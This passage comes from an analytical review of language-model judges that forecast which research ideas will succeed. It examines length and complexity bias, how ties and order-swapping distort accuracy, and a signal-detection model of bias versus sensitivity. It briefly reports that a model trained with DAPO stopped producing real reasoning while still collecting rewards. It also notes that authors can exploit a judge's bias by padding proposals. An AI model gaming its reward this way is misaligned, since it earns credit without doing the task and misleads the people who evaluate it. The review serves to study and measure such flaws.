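*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model and gives exact figures for length. The researchers collected results from Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods on thousands of benchmarks, and made 11,488 pairs of ideas, 869 of them for testing. Each pair concerns a single benchmark, so an idea can win one comparison and lose another. They kept pairs whose scores differed by about one, two or three standard deviations, which excluded the closest calls.

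The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in several ways. Plain fine-tuning taught it to name the winner directly. The other versions used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers with reasoning and gets a reward when its final choice is correct. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are two such methods. They first trained some versions on examples of reasoning taken from papers or written by GPT-5.

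| Training | Overall accuracy | Longer-wins pairs | Shorter-wins pairs | Length gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 77.1% | 78.5% | 75.8% | +2.7 (−2.8 to 8.3) |
| DAPO | 72.7% | 78.7% | 66.3% | +12.3 (6.5 to 18.2) |
| Reasoning from papers, then DAPO | 71.4% | 77.4% | 64.7% | +12.7 (6.5 to 18.8) |
| Reasoning from papers, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 73.8% | 69.0% | +4.8 (−1.2 to 10.8) |
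| Reasoning by GPT-5, then DAPO | 68.9% | 72.7% | 64.9% | +7.9 (1.7 to 14.0) |

The plain fine-tuned model was the most accurate and had no statistically significant length gap, though a moderate bias is still possible because the interval extends to 8.3 points. All three versions trained with DAPO had a significant gap. On the hardest pairs, with scores about one standard deviation apart, the gap for the version trained with DAPO alone grew to 19.8 points, and the Dr. GRPO version also had a significant gap of 9.1 points. A model may rely more on length when it has fewer other cues.

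The training labels don't explain these gaps. The longer idea was better in 51.8% of the training pairs and the shorter one in 48.0%, so preferring length would have earned a model almost no extra reward. Mule and colleagues suggest that rewarding only the final choice may strengthen superficial habits. Learning to reason is an unlikely cause. The model trained with DAPO alone stopped producing real reasoning during training but still received rewards, and its length gap was about the same as that of the version that wrote coherent explanations.

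Recency correlated more closely with the labels. The newer idea was better in 57% of training pairs and the older one in 18%, with the rest from the same year. The plain fine-tuned model was 17.5 points more accurate when the newer idea won, although the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues argue that this reflects real progress in the field. Newer methods may also be more elaborate, so a preference for complexity could explain part of the gap, but Mule and colleagues didn't test complexity separately.

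They did test wording by having Gemini 2.5 Pro restate the winning idea in every pair without changing any technical detail. No version's accuracy changed significantly. This shows that the trained models don't depend on particular phrases, but Gemini was instructed to change wording and sentence structure, not length.

### Untrained judges and unsound proposals

The strongest evidence that ordinary judges fail to reject weak ideas comes from *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reduced each of 1,099 ICLR submissions to a hypothesis and a plan of experiments, without the results. Twelve language models with no special training for the task then classified the proposals as high or low in soundness, meaning whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis.

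The labels come from ICLR reviewers' soundness scores. Ho and colleagues kept papers whose reviewers largely agreed and left out those with middling scores, leaving 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones. They also tried a strict prompt that told the judge to choose "low" unless the evidence for a sound design was clear. For comparison, they classified the proposals by length alone, with the cutoff halfway between the average lengths of the sound and unsound ones.

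| Judge | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12, standard prompt | 74.0% | 91.8% | 17.8 |
| Average of 12, strict prompt | 19.9% | 36.2% | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 35.4% | 74.6% | 39.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard prompt | 71.8% | 97.2% | 25.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 27.8% | 66.4% | 38.6 |
| Length alone | 41.5% | 63.3% | 21.8 |

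With the standard prompt, the judges approved almost three quarters of the unsound proposals. The strict prompt made them reject far more proposals, both sound and unsound, but on average it didn't help them tell the two apart. GPT-5.4, the best judge with the standard prompt, rejected every proposal with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6, however, did get better at separating sound proposals from unsound ones with the strict prompt.

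Length alone separated sound from unsound proposals slightly better than the average judge did. The comparison favours length, because Ho and colleagues used the labels to set the length cutoff. Even so, a language model that reads the whole plan ought to beat a word count comfortably, and most of these judges did not. Ho and colleagues didn't report whether the judges approved longer proposals more often, so the result doesn't show that the judges relied on length.

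The reviewers had seen the finished papers, so their scores might reflect results that the judges could not know. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers assess 327 of the proposals using the same text the judges saw. In that sample, the judges approved 64.8% of the proposals the researchers called unsound and 65.3% of those the reviewers had marked unsound. Missing information about results therefore doesn't explain the failure.

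The judges' written explanations suggest what went wrong. One proposal claimed that its speech-processing method would be more efficient but included no plan to measure efficiency. GPT-5.4 pointed this out and approved the proposal anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the measurements might be implied. Ho and colleagues suspect that judges give too much weight to familiar benchmarks, baselines and extra experiments, and too little to problems they have noticed. This tendency could favour proposals with long lists of experiments, which would make it a form of bias towards complexity. But the suspicion comes from a handful of examples.

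These findings are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues because the tasks differ. A judge that compares two ideas has to reject one, while a judge that reads proposals one at a time can approve them all and might still rank them well if asked to compare them. Soundness also differs from success, since a method can work even if its inventor planned poor experiments, and a well-designed experiment can show that an idea fails.

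### Whether the ability comes from training on outcomes

Training on outcomes improves prediction. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 51.9% to 77.0% on the test by Wen and colleagues, and a small Qwen model's score from 20.1% to 77.1% on the leaderboard pairs, where GPT-5 scored 61.1% without such training. Bansal and colleagues conclude from earlier work that models trained on past outcomes give the best results for research ideas.

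However, much of the small model's improvement came from consistency. Before training, it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 29% of pairs, but was right on 69% of those. After plain fine-tuning, it was consistent on 94% of pairs and right on 82% of those. If training had made it equally consistent without improving its judgement, it would have scored about 65%, so roughly 45 of the 57 points it gained may be due to consistency. This is a rough estimate, because the pairs on which the untrained model was consistent may have been easier than the rest.

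The training data also mattered. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write out its reasoning for the training pairs, kept the reasoning that led to correct predictions, and trained the model on it. Accuracy fell to 48.0%. Mule and colleagues found that putting three solved examples in the prompt didn't help GPT-5 either. Its score went from 61.1% to 60.4%.

A larger body of experience can improve predictions. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Knowledge from these records raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27 for new experiments in the same setting. Across 13 models, adding such knowledge could improve the rankings more than switching models or allowing more reasoning.

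Untrained models can still reject some flawed proposals. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced the datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The altered proposals kept the same hypothesis and number of experiments, so GPT-5.4 rejected even elaborate plans. Recognising such an obvious mismatch requires general knowledge but no experience of which methods tend to outperform others.

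In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a harder problem to models that hadn't been trained for it. The models had to pick the higher-scoring program in each of 18,438 pairs, which AI agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time, so complexity was almost useless as a guide. Given a short report about the data, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, so both were using something other than complexity. They could still have leaned towards complicated programs, as the study didn't check whether they were less accurate when the simpler program had scored higher.

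The benefit of outcome training may also be limited to familiar kinds of research. Mule and colleagues trained their model mostly on language tasks. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the plain fine-tuned model scored 45.7%, compared with 46.0% for GPT-5. These pairs included close calls that the main test had left out, and GPT-5's score fell too, so the drop is partly due to difficulty, but the trained model also lost its 16-point lead over GPT-5.

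Neither Wen and colleagues nor Mule and colleagues report their model's length gap before training, so it is unclear whether training on outcomes reduced an existing bias or improved prediction while leaving the preference for length or complexity much the same. High accuracy doesn't settle the question, because the DAPO models predicted outcomes far better than the untrained model and still had length gaps of 8 to 13 points.

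## What test sets can show: ties and labels that correlate with length

A length gap depends on the test pairs as well as the judge. When the longer text is usually the better one, a judge can score well by picking the longer text, and even a judge that ignores length can show a gap. The treatment of ties can also change the size of the gap.

### Why longer ideas tend to win

When a test set takes its ideas from published papers, length can predict the winner, because papers describe their own methods most fully and usually report that those methods won. To avoid this, Wen and colleagues summarised each competing method from its original paper and discarded competitors whose original paper they couldn't find.

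Mule and colleagues found the same problem on leaderboards, where an entry often links to a paper that only ran someone else's method and describes it in little detail. They used a language model to trace each method to its original paper, had two experts check the uncertain cases, and downloaded another 908 papers as a result.

Going back to the original papers removes an artefact of how people write papers, but labels may still correlate with length. Later methods often add parts to earlier ones, so they can take longer to describe and also score higher. A test set without that correlation would misrepresent the ideas.

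### What the base rate does to accuracy

Write p for the base rate, the share of pairs in which the longer text is better, leaving length ties aside. Then

accuracy = p × (accuracy on longer-wins pairs) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on shorter-wins pairs)

If the longer text wins in a share p of the pairs and the shorter text wins in the rest, a rule that always picks the longer text has an accuracy of exactly p.

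Suppose p is 0.60 and a judge is right in 80% of longer-wins pairs and 70% of shorter-wins pairs. In 100 pairs, it gets 48 of the 60 longer-wins pairs and 28 of the 40 shorter-wins pairs right, for an accuracy of 76%. It picks the longer text 60 times, in the 48 longer-wins pairs it gets right and the 12 shorter-wins pairs it gets wrong. The judge therefore picks the longer text as often as the longer text is better, but still has a length gap of 10 points.

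The gap appears even though the judge errs equally often in each direction. It wrongly picks the shorter text 12 times and the longer text 12 times, but 12 errors are 20% of 60 pairs and 30% of 40. If the same judge kept its two accuracies on test sets with other base rates, it would look quite different:

| Base rate | Judge's accuracy | Judge picks the longer text | Always picking the longer text scores |
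|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| 60% | 76% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 78% | 70% | 80% |

When the longer text is better in 50% of pairs, the judge picks it too often. When this base rate is 80%, the judge doesn't pick the longer text often enough and is less accurate than a rule that always picks it. The judge's length gap is 10 points in both cases. A judge with no gap, right in 76% of pairs whether the longer or the shorter text is better, would pick the longer text only 55% of the time at a base rate of 60%. A judge with no gap can match the base rate only if it is perfect or the base rate is 50%.

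A gap alone therefore doesn't prove that a judge overuses length. The shorter-wins pairs may be harder for some other reason, or the judge may have learned, correctly, that longer ideas usually win. The second explanation is much weaker when longer ideas win about half the time, as they did in the pairs Mule and colleagues used to train their DAPO models.

### Trivial rules as a check

Scoring the word-count rule as if it were a judge quickly shows whether length predicts the labels. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *IDEAREWARD* for a benchmark of research ideas with three kinds of label. Some pairs match an accepted conference submission with a rejected one, some match a paper with a similar but less cited one, and 100 pairs have labels from two experts. Xin and colleagues also tried rules that count the datasets or the baselines (existing methods for comparison) that a proposal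 names.

| Rule or judge | Review pairs | Citation pairs | Expert-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More words | 50.1% | 48.7% | 55.0% |
| More datasets named | 51.0% | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| More baselines named | 57.0% | 44.0% | 69.0% |
| Best of 23 existing judges | 62.8% | 60.6% | 86.0% |

Word count doesn't predict the review and citation labels, so a judge can't score well on them by preferring longer proposals. On these pairs, that preference would lower its accuracy. Length is unrelated to the labels partly because the researchers had a language model rewrite every paper as a proposal with the same five fields, which gave rejected papers descriptions as full as those of accepted ones. The proposals that people and models submit to a real filter aren't rewritten this way.

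The number of baselines is a better predictor than length. On the review pairs, picking the plan with more baselines beat 15 of the 23 judges and came within a point of GPT-5.5, which scored 58.0%. Reviewers may well reward thorough comparisons, so the number of baselines could reflect some real merit. On the citation pairs the rule did worse than chance, and the opposite rule, favouring fewer baselines, would have scored about 56%. A judge that favoured long lists of comparisons would therefore score well on the review labels and poorly on the citation labels. Xin and colleagues ran these rules while still developing the benchmark, so the figures may differ somewhat on the final pairs.

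Zheng and colleagues tested complexity in the same way on their pairs of machine-learning programs. They had a language model rate the complexity of each program's code engineering, model architecture and data handling from 1 to 10, then picked the program with the higher total. This rule was right in 50.8% of the 18,438 pairs, so choosing the more complex program doesn't help across the whole set, but it could help on some of the 26 tasks and hurt on others. If so, a judge that favoured complexity would have an advantage on some tasks that can't be seen in the overall figure.

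### Outcome ties

Researchers usually drop outcome ties because neither idea is really better, but these pairs are also the cases in which added complexity bought nothing.

Suppose a test set has 100 pairs, each made of a simple idea and the same idea with one extra component. The component improves the results in 30 pairs, worsens them in 20 and makes no difference in 50. One judge always picks the more complicated version. A more discerning judge picks that version in the 50 pairs where the component changes the results, for better or worse, and calls the other 50 pairs equal.

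If the researchers drop the outcome ties, both judges are right in 30 of the remaining 50 pairs, a score of 60%. Over all 100 pairs, the indiscriminate judge recommended a complicated idea that brought no benefit 70 times, and the discerning judge did so 20 times. The test can't detect this difference, which would matter a good deal to a laboratory that has to build and run the ideas.

Test sets also differ in what they count as a tie. Wen and colleagues drop a pair if both ideas win on the same number of benchmarks. Their test pairs have 3.4 benchmarks on average. With three benchmarks, one idea nearly always wins at least two, even if the methods are equally good and the differences are noise. Such a pair stays in the test set with an essentially random label. A pair that splits four benchmarks two to two is dropped, even if each idea wins its two by a wide margin. Random labels also limit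 the score a judge can reach. If a fifth of the pairs had them, a perfect judge would get about 90%.

Mule and colleagues used the size of the difference instead, and left out pairs whose scores were less than 0.8 standard deviations apart. Excluding these pairs makes the labels more reliable but removes nearly all the cases where an addition made little difference. Xin and colleagues likewise required a gap of at least half a point in average review score, or one citation rate at least twice the other.

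Zheng and colleagues say they discarded ambiguous pairs, but the number of programs they list for each task allows 18,786 pairs, so they removed only 348, or 2%. More than half of those came from one task, predicting the popularity of pet photos, so many close calls must remain. Even running both programs and comparing their scores on validation data identified the better one only 72.2% of the time. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and to differences between the validation and test data, and near-ties probably contribute as well. An accuracy of 61.5% on these pairs is therefore more impressive than it looks.

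Outcome ties could also be used to test for length bias. When two ideas of different lengths worked equally well, a judge without length bias should pick the longer one about half the time. *AudioJudge* used this approach for spoken answers that people had rated as equal. The test sets of research ideas discard tied pairs, which rules out this test. Wen and colleagues excluded ties even from the 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out at great expense, leaving 33.

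### Length ties

Pairs of texts of about equal length can serve as a control group, because length can neither help nor mislead the judge. Suppose a judge is right in 85% of pairs where the longer text is the correct choice, 77% of pairs of about equal length and 69% of pairs where the shorter text is correct. We would expect this pattern from a bias towards longer texts, which raises accuracy when the longer text is correct and lowers it when the shorter one is. If the figures were 77%, 77% and 61%, length bias would be a less likely cause, because it should also have raised accuracy in the first group. The pairs where the shorter text is correct may simply be harder.

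The length gap depends partly on how close two lengths must be to count as a tie, which is a matter of choice. Descriptions of 230 and 250 words are tied under a 10% limit, but not if word counts must match exactly. A wider limit moves pairs with small differences into the control group and leaves only large differences in the other two. If a judge reacts more strongly to large differences, its length gap will grow as the limit widens, even though the judge hasn't changed.

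Wen and colleagues sorted their pairs into these three groups. When testing whether the system favours newer ideas, they treated two ideas as equally recent if they came out within three months of each other. They give no such limit for length, so readers can't reproduce the split or tell how much the lengths differed in the control group. In the training pairs of Mule and colleagues, the longer idea won 51.8% of the time and the shorter one 48.0%, which leaves 0.2% for length ties. Mule and colleagues evidently counted lengths as tied only if they were equal or nearly equal, so they had almost no control group.

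Two proposals tied on length can still differ in complexity, so a judge that favoured complexity could do so in the control group as much as anywhere else.

### Judge ties

Judges also produce ties, either by calling two texts equal or by giving them the same score. Xin and colleagues found that language models restricted to whole-number ratings often gave identical scores in more than 40% to 60% of pairs. Their own reward model, which outputs decimals, tied in about 1% of pairs or less.

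Researchers can drop pairs that the judge calls ties, give half credit for them or count them as errors. Suppose a judge sees 50 longer-wins pairs and 50 shorter-wins pairs, and calls 20 in each group ties. It gets 24 right and 6 wrong in the first group, and 18 right and 12 wrong in the second.

| Treatment of ties | Longer-wins pairs | Shorter-wins pairs | Overall | Length gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
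| Dropped | 80% | 60% | 70% | 20 points |
| Half credit | 68% | 56% | 62% | 12 points |
| Counted as errors | 48% | 36% | 42% | 12 points |

Depending on how ties are scored, the same verdicts give an accuracy between 42% and 70%, and the length gap changes by eight points. Dropping ties shows how the judge behaves when it states a preference, but it lets a judge improve its score by calling hard pairs ties. Half credit, which Xin and colleagues use, gives the accuracy of someone who follows the judge and tosses a coin when it has no preference. It also shrinks the length gap in proportion to the share of ties, so a judge that ties on half its pairs can appear less biased than one that never ties. Counting ties as errors suits a task where one text is better and the user needs an answer, but it penalizes uncertainty as heavily as a wrong choice.

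People vary even more in how readily they call a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two researchers ranked proposals on ten topics. One called a tie in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, while the other researcher and the two model judges did so in at most 17% on any criterion. The two researchers gave the same verdict in 44% of comparisons and opposite verdicts in only 10%. In the remaining 46%, one had a preference and the other saw a tie, so their measured agreement depends heavily on how ties are counted. On clarity, they gave the same verdict in only 20% of comparisons but never opposite verdicts.

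### The order-swap rule and what counts as guessing

Under the order-swap rule, a judge that guesses afresh each time earns 25% rather than 50%, and other simple strategies fare differently.

| Judge | Average accuracy in a single order | Order-swap score |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the text it reads first | 50% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer text, base rate 50% | 50% | 50% |
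| Always picks the longer text, base rate 60% | 60% | 60% |

The rule penalizes judges that respond to position but not judges that respond to length. A judge that always picks the longer text gives the same verdict in either order, so it keeps its full score. Training that only replaced random verdicts with a fixed preference for length would raise the score from 25% to 50%.

When Mule and colleagues ran an untrained Qwen3-8B on the test pairs of Wen and colleagues, it scored 2.7%. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model was most likely choosing by position almost every time. After training on leaderboard results with Dr. GRPO, it scored 67.5%. Most of that rise could come from learning to apply any fixed rule. Only the part above what the best such rule would score is evidence that the model learned something about merit.

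How close GPT-4.1's untrained score of 51.9% on the same test came to guessing depends on how often it changed its verdict. When a judge changes its verdict, it is right in one of the two orders, so

average accuracy in a single order = order-swap score + ½ × (share of pairs with a changed verdict)

If GPT-4.1 never changed its verdict, its accuracy in a single order was 51.9%, which is close to guessing. If all its failures were changed verdicts, its accuracy was about 76%. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these cases. On a sample of 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without retrieved papers and 38.8% when it could read only the abstracts of related work. Although both scores are below 50%, its judgments may not have been worse than chance.

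The comparison with human experts mixes the two scales. Each expert judged a pair once, so guessing would score 50%, and the panel scored 48.9%. If Wen and colleagues applied the order-swap rule to their system here as they did elsewhere, its 64.4% on the same 45 pairs understates its lead over the experts. Comparisons between studies mix the scales too. Zheng and colleagues put the better program first in half of their pairs and took one verdict for each, so guessing scores 50%. Relative to guessing, DeepSeek-V3.2's 61.5% on those programs is therefore weaker than GPT-5's 61.1% on the leaderboard pairs.

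The order-swap rule also makes the length gap harder to interpret. An error in a shorter-wins pair can mean that the judge chose the longer text in both orders or that its verdict changed with the order, and only the former shows a preference for length. Verdicts still change often enough to matter. On significance and clarity, Claude Opus 4.8 kept its verdict in 72% to 76% of the comparisons in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, so it could not have scored above 76% on either criterion under this rule. Counting how often a judge picks the longer text in both orders, and how often it picks the shorter text in both, would separate length bias from inconsistency.

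### Rebalancing, matching and reporting subsets

One way to correct an unbalanced test set is to discard pairs in which the longer text wins until they are only as common as pairs in which the shorter one wins. In the example with a base rate of 60%, this means discarding 20 of the 100 pairs, which lowers the judge's accuracy from 76% to 75% and the word-count rule's from 60% to 50%. Averaging the judge's accuracies on the two subsets makes the same correction without discarding any data, since (80% + 70%) / 2 is also 75%. Rebalancing removes the advantage of relying on length, as it did for informativeness in the image tests by Zou and colleagues, but it doesn't change the judge's behaviour, so the length gap stays at 10 points with either method.

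Even when a test set has equal numbers of longer and shorter winners, the size of the length difference can still predict the label. This happens if the longer text wins mostly when it is much longer and the shorter one wins mostly when the difference is slight. Singhal and colleagues dealt with this in their training data by balancing the winners separately at each size of difference. A set balanced for length can still be unbalanced for something related to length, as the baseline counts in Xin and colleagues' review pairs show.

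Another approach is to use only pairs of similar length. JudgeBench, a 2024 test set, partly did this by pairing a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so that the two would be similar in style. Matched pairs show how well a judge does when length can't help it, but they can't show whether the judge prefers long texts, because the two texts barely differ in length. They may also be untypical of research ideas, since they will often compare a brief description of a complicated method with a wordy description of a simple one.

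Reporting each subset separately keeps the most information. From the accuracy and number of pairs for longer-wins pairs, shorter-wins pairs and length ties, a reader can calculate the length gap, the rebalanced accuracy and the score of the word-count rule. Xin and colleagues used a subset where a shortcut fails to check for a different bias. Their reward models had chosen the better idea in 98% to 100% of pairs that set a person's idea against a language model's, but part of the training data had simply labelled the human idea as better. They therefore built 60 pairs in which the language model's idea was stronger. A judge that always preferred the human idea would score zero on these pairs, and the two reward models scored 71.6% and 76.7%. The models clearly do more than detect who wrote an idea, but the drop of more than 20 points suggests that authorship had been helping them, unless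 the new pairs were harder for other reasons. A set made only of shorter-wins pairs would test for reliance on length in the same way.

However, the subsets are small, and a gap is the difference between two uncertain numbers. For the 869 test pairs of Mule and colleagues, the 95% interval around the plain fine-tuned model's gap is about ±5.5 points. For their 91 easiest pairs, it would be about ±15 points. Wen and colleagues have 1,585 pairs, which would give an interval of about ±4 points even if none were length ties, so the "slight bias" they report could be negligible or large enough to matter. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take nearly 7,000 independent pairs at similar accuracy. The 18,438 pairs of programs combine only 895 programs, each of which appears in many pairs, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with that many independent pairs.

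## How bias and sensitivity to merit can coexist

A length gap shows that a judge is more accurate when the longer text is the better one, but not how well it recognises merit. Signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, uses separate numbers for sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells the better option from the worse one, and bias is how far it leans towards one kind of answer regardless of merit.

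In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe language models that had to decide whether a request called for a software tool. Balanced accuracy alone barely distinguishes Gemma-2-9b (0.65) from Phi-3.5-mini (0.64), but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

Dong and colleagues also shifted the bias of four models with no significant change in sensitivity. They made models readier to act by altering their internal activations, then trained the four models to imitate their own altered versions. Other interventions affect both properties. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity and also shifted bias. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected both as well.

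### A noisy signal and a fixed bonus

Suppose a judge compares two research ideas and forms an impression of which is better. On average, the impression favours the better idea by an amount m, but random error shifts it up or down for each pair. The errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so m is the strength of the signal relative to the noise.

The judge picks the better idea whenever its impression, including error, is above zero. This happens with probability Φ(m), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For example, Φ(−0.5) is 31%, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(0.5) is 69% and Φ(1) is 84%.

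Now suppose the judge adds a fixed bonus b to whichever idea has a favoured feature, such as greater complexity. The bonus helps when the better idea has the feature and hurts when the worse idea has it:

accuracy when the better idea has the feature = Φ(m + b)

accuracy when the better idea lacks it = Φ(m − b)

A judge with m = 1 and b = 0.5 is clearly biased, but it still picks the better idea 69% of the time when the bias works against that idea, compared with 93% when the bias favors it.

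The same pattern occurs in experiments on perception where people must say which of two intervals contained a faint signal. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* explains that people who favour one interval are right more often when the signal is in that interval, even though their sensitivity is the same for both.

### What the flagged features imply

Averaged over the 34 features that Wen and colleagues flagged, their system was right on 82.1% of pairs when the winning idea had more of the feature and 61.3% when it did not. Since Φ(0.92) is about 82.1% and Φ(0.29) is about 61.3%, m + b is 0.92 and m − b is 0.29, so m ≈ 0.60 and b ≈ 0.32. These values, like the other calculations from the model below, are illustrations. Wen and colleagues did not fit such a model.

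Without the bonus, the system would be correct about 73% of the time in both groups. The bonus raises accuracy by about 9 percentage points in one group and lowers it by about 11 in the other.

A judge with the same bonus but no sensitivity to merit would be right about 62% of the time in one group and 38% in the other. If a bonus alone had produced the 82.1% accuracy in the first group, accuracy in the second would have been only 17.9%. It was 61.3%, which is evidence that the judge is sensitive to merit.

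The same calculation gives smaller bonuses for the other features:

| Feature | Sensitivity (m) | Bonus (b) | Accuracy without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 34 flagged | 0.60 | 0.32 | 73% |
| Average of all 289 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 75% |
| More detailed description | 0.66 | 0.11 | 74% |
| Advanced mathematics | 0.73 | 0.10 | 77% |

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found bias and sensitivity to merit in the same judges. They built pools of 30 answers, each with exactly five that were fully correct, and added empty elaboration to some answers regardless of correctness. DeepSeek-V4-flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both favoured the elaborated answers, yet each identified all five correct answers in all three of its pools. Llama-3.1-8B, whose estimated bonus for elaboration was about three to four times as large, found only half of the correct answers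 on average.

### What the calculation assumes

The model has two unknowns and is fitted to two accuracies, so it will always fit, and the fit is not evidence that it is right. Its most doubtful assumption is that the pairs in both groups are equally difficult. A judge with no bonus would produce the same two accuracies if m were 0.92 in one group and 0.29 in the other. Wen and colleagues lean towards this explanation, arguing that complicated but ineffective ideas are inherently harder to predict. Adding or removing the feature without changing an idea's merit would settle which explanation is right, because difficulty would stay the same.

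The model also assumes that the judge's errors are equally spread in both groups. Cacioli fitted models that relax this assumption, but fitting them requires more than two accuracy figures.

Some features of Wen and colleagues' test probably distort the estimates:

- They flagged features for low accuracy in the second group. Some will have qualified partly by chance, which makes the average bonus look too large.
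- If the two ideas were alike on the feature, and so earned no bonus, in a third of the second group, m would be about 0.54 and b about 0.38.
- The order-swap rule lowers both accuracies. If the system changed its verdict on 10% of pairs in each group, its accuracies in a single order would be 87.1% and 66.3%, which gives m ≈ 0.78 and b ≈ 0.36.
- The figures are averages over 34 features, and no single feature need have these values of m and b.

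None of these adjustments removes either the sensitivity or the bonus, but together they make the second decimal place meaningless.

The calculation is possible only because experiments had shown which idea was better. Suppose a judge's verdicts imply that it rates a complex idea 0.9 above a simple one. That gap might be all merit, or 0.6 merit and a 0.3 bonus for complexity. Xu and colleagues prove that verdicts on a fixed set of texts can't distinguish between these explanations if the merit of each text is unknown. When they collected 26 times as many comparisons, they learned nothing more about the split. *Skewed Score* (2025) estimates a separate length effect for each judge from the difference in token counts. Without a record of merit, such an estimate can include a justified preference for better content.

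We also can't tell from b why a judge leans towards a feature. The judge may rate complex ideas as more likely to work, or it may tend to name the complex one when asked to choose. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* similarly argues that a simple two-choice task can't separate an animal's distorted perception from a habit of giving one response.

Dong and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by reversing the question and asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four of 16 models, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a bias toward the word "no". For research ideas, an evaluator could also ask the judge which idea will do worse. If the judge names the complex idea in answer to both questions, its answers reflect a tendency to name that idea rather than an assessment that complexity helps.

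### When a bonus makes a judge more accurate

A bonus can improve accuracy if ideas with the feature win more often than ideas without it. Let p be the share of pairs in which the better idea has the feature. Then

accuracy = p × Φ(m + b) + (1 − p) × Φ(m − b)

Raising b gains correct verdicts in one group and loses them in the other. The best value is where a small increase gains exactly as many as it loses:

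p × φ(m + b) = (1 − p) × φ(m − b)

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. Because φ(m − b) / φ(m + b) equals exp(2mb), taking logarithms gives

best b = ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2m)

This matches the standard formula in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024), where the best shift is the log odds divided by d′, the usual measure of sensitivity. In the notation here, d′ is 2m.

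If the more complex idea wins about 59% of pairs, the best bonus for a judge with m = 0.60 is 0.32, which raises accuracy only from 72.7% to 73.6%. A judge with half the sensitivity should use twice the bonus, because it has less other information to go on. A judge with no sensitivity would do best to pick the more complex idea every time.

Wen and colleagues don't report how often the winner had more of each flagged feature, but this can be roughly estimated from their accuracies. The system was right on 77% of all test pairs, averaging 82.1% where the winner had more of a flagged feature and 61.3% on the rest. These figures imply that the winner had more of the feature in about three quarters of pairs, the highest share Wen and colleagues allowed. At that rate the best bonus would be about 0.9, so the system may have favoured these features less than it should have to maximise accuracy.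 This is uncertain, because the language model that sorted the pairs may have labelled too many winners as having more of a feature.

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* explains that the best bonus depends on the gains and losses from each kind of decision as well as the odds. Complex ideas usually cost more to build and test. If they win 59% of pairs but wrongly choosing one costs about 1.5 times as much as wrongly choosing a simple one, the best bonus is close to zero.

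### When the base rate changes or authors exploit the bonus

A bonus that suits one test set can be harmful on another. The table keeps m at 0.60 and b at 0.32 and changes only how often the more complex idea wins.

| Complex idea wins | Accuracy with the bonus | Accuracy without it | Always picking the complex idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.9% | 72.7% | 80% |
| 59% | 73.6% | 72.7% | 59% |
| 50% | 71.7% | 72.7% | 50% |
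| 20% | 65.5% | 72.7% | 20% |

The bonus helps only if complex ideas win more than about 55% of pairs. A judge trained on published papers could learn a bonus that fits those papers. The same bonus would make the judge less accurate on a pool of machine-written proposals in which the extra parts rarely help.

Existing test sets vary in how often the longer answer is better. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge LLMBar, a set of human-labeled answer pairs. In its ordinary pairs, the longer answer was better 56% of the time and the judge picked it 55% of the time. In one group of pairs designed to mislead judges, the longer answer was better only 13% of the time, but the judge picked it 40% of the time. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of length bias.

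The two-parameter model suggests a different explanation. The judge agreed with the labels on only 58% of the misleading pairs. If changed verdicts are counted the same way in all three rates, the judge was right on about 42% of longer-wins pairs and 60% of shorter-wins pairs. That makes m close to zero and b slightly negative, so the judge had lost nearly all its sensitivity to merit and didn't favour longer answers. A judge that guesses picks the longer answer half the time, even if longer answers rarely deserve to win. The 42% comes from a small share of the pairs, so the slight lean towards shorter answers may be due to chance.

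Authors can also change the base rate once they know what a judge favours. With the same values of m and b, a weak idea wins 27% of the time against a stronger one when neither has the feature. If the weak idea's author adds the feature without improving the idea, it wins 39% of the time. If both authors add the feature, the bonus cancels out and the weak idea wins 27% of the time again, but both proposals are more elaborate.

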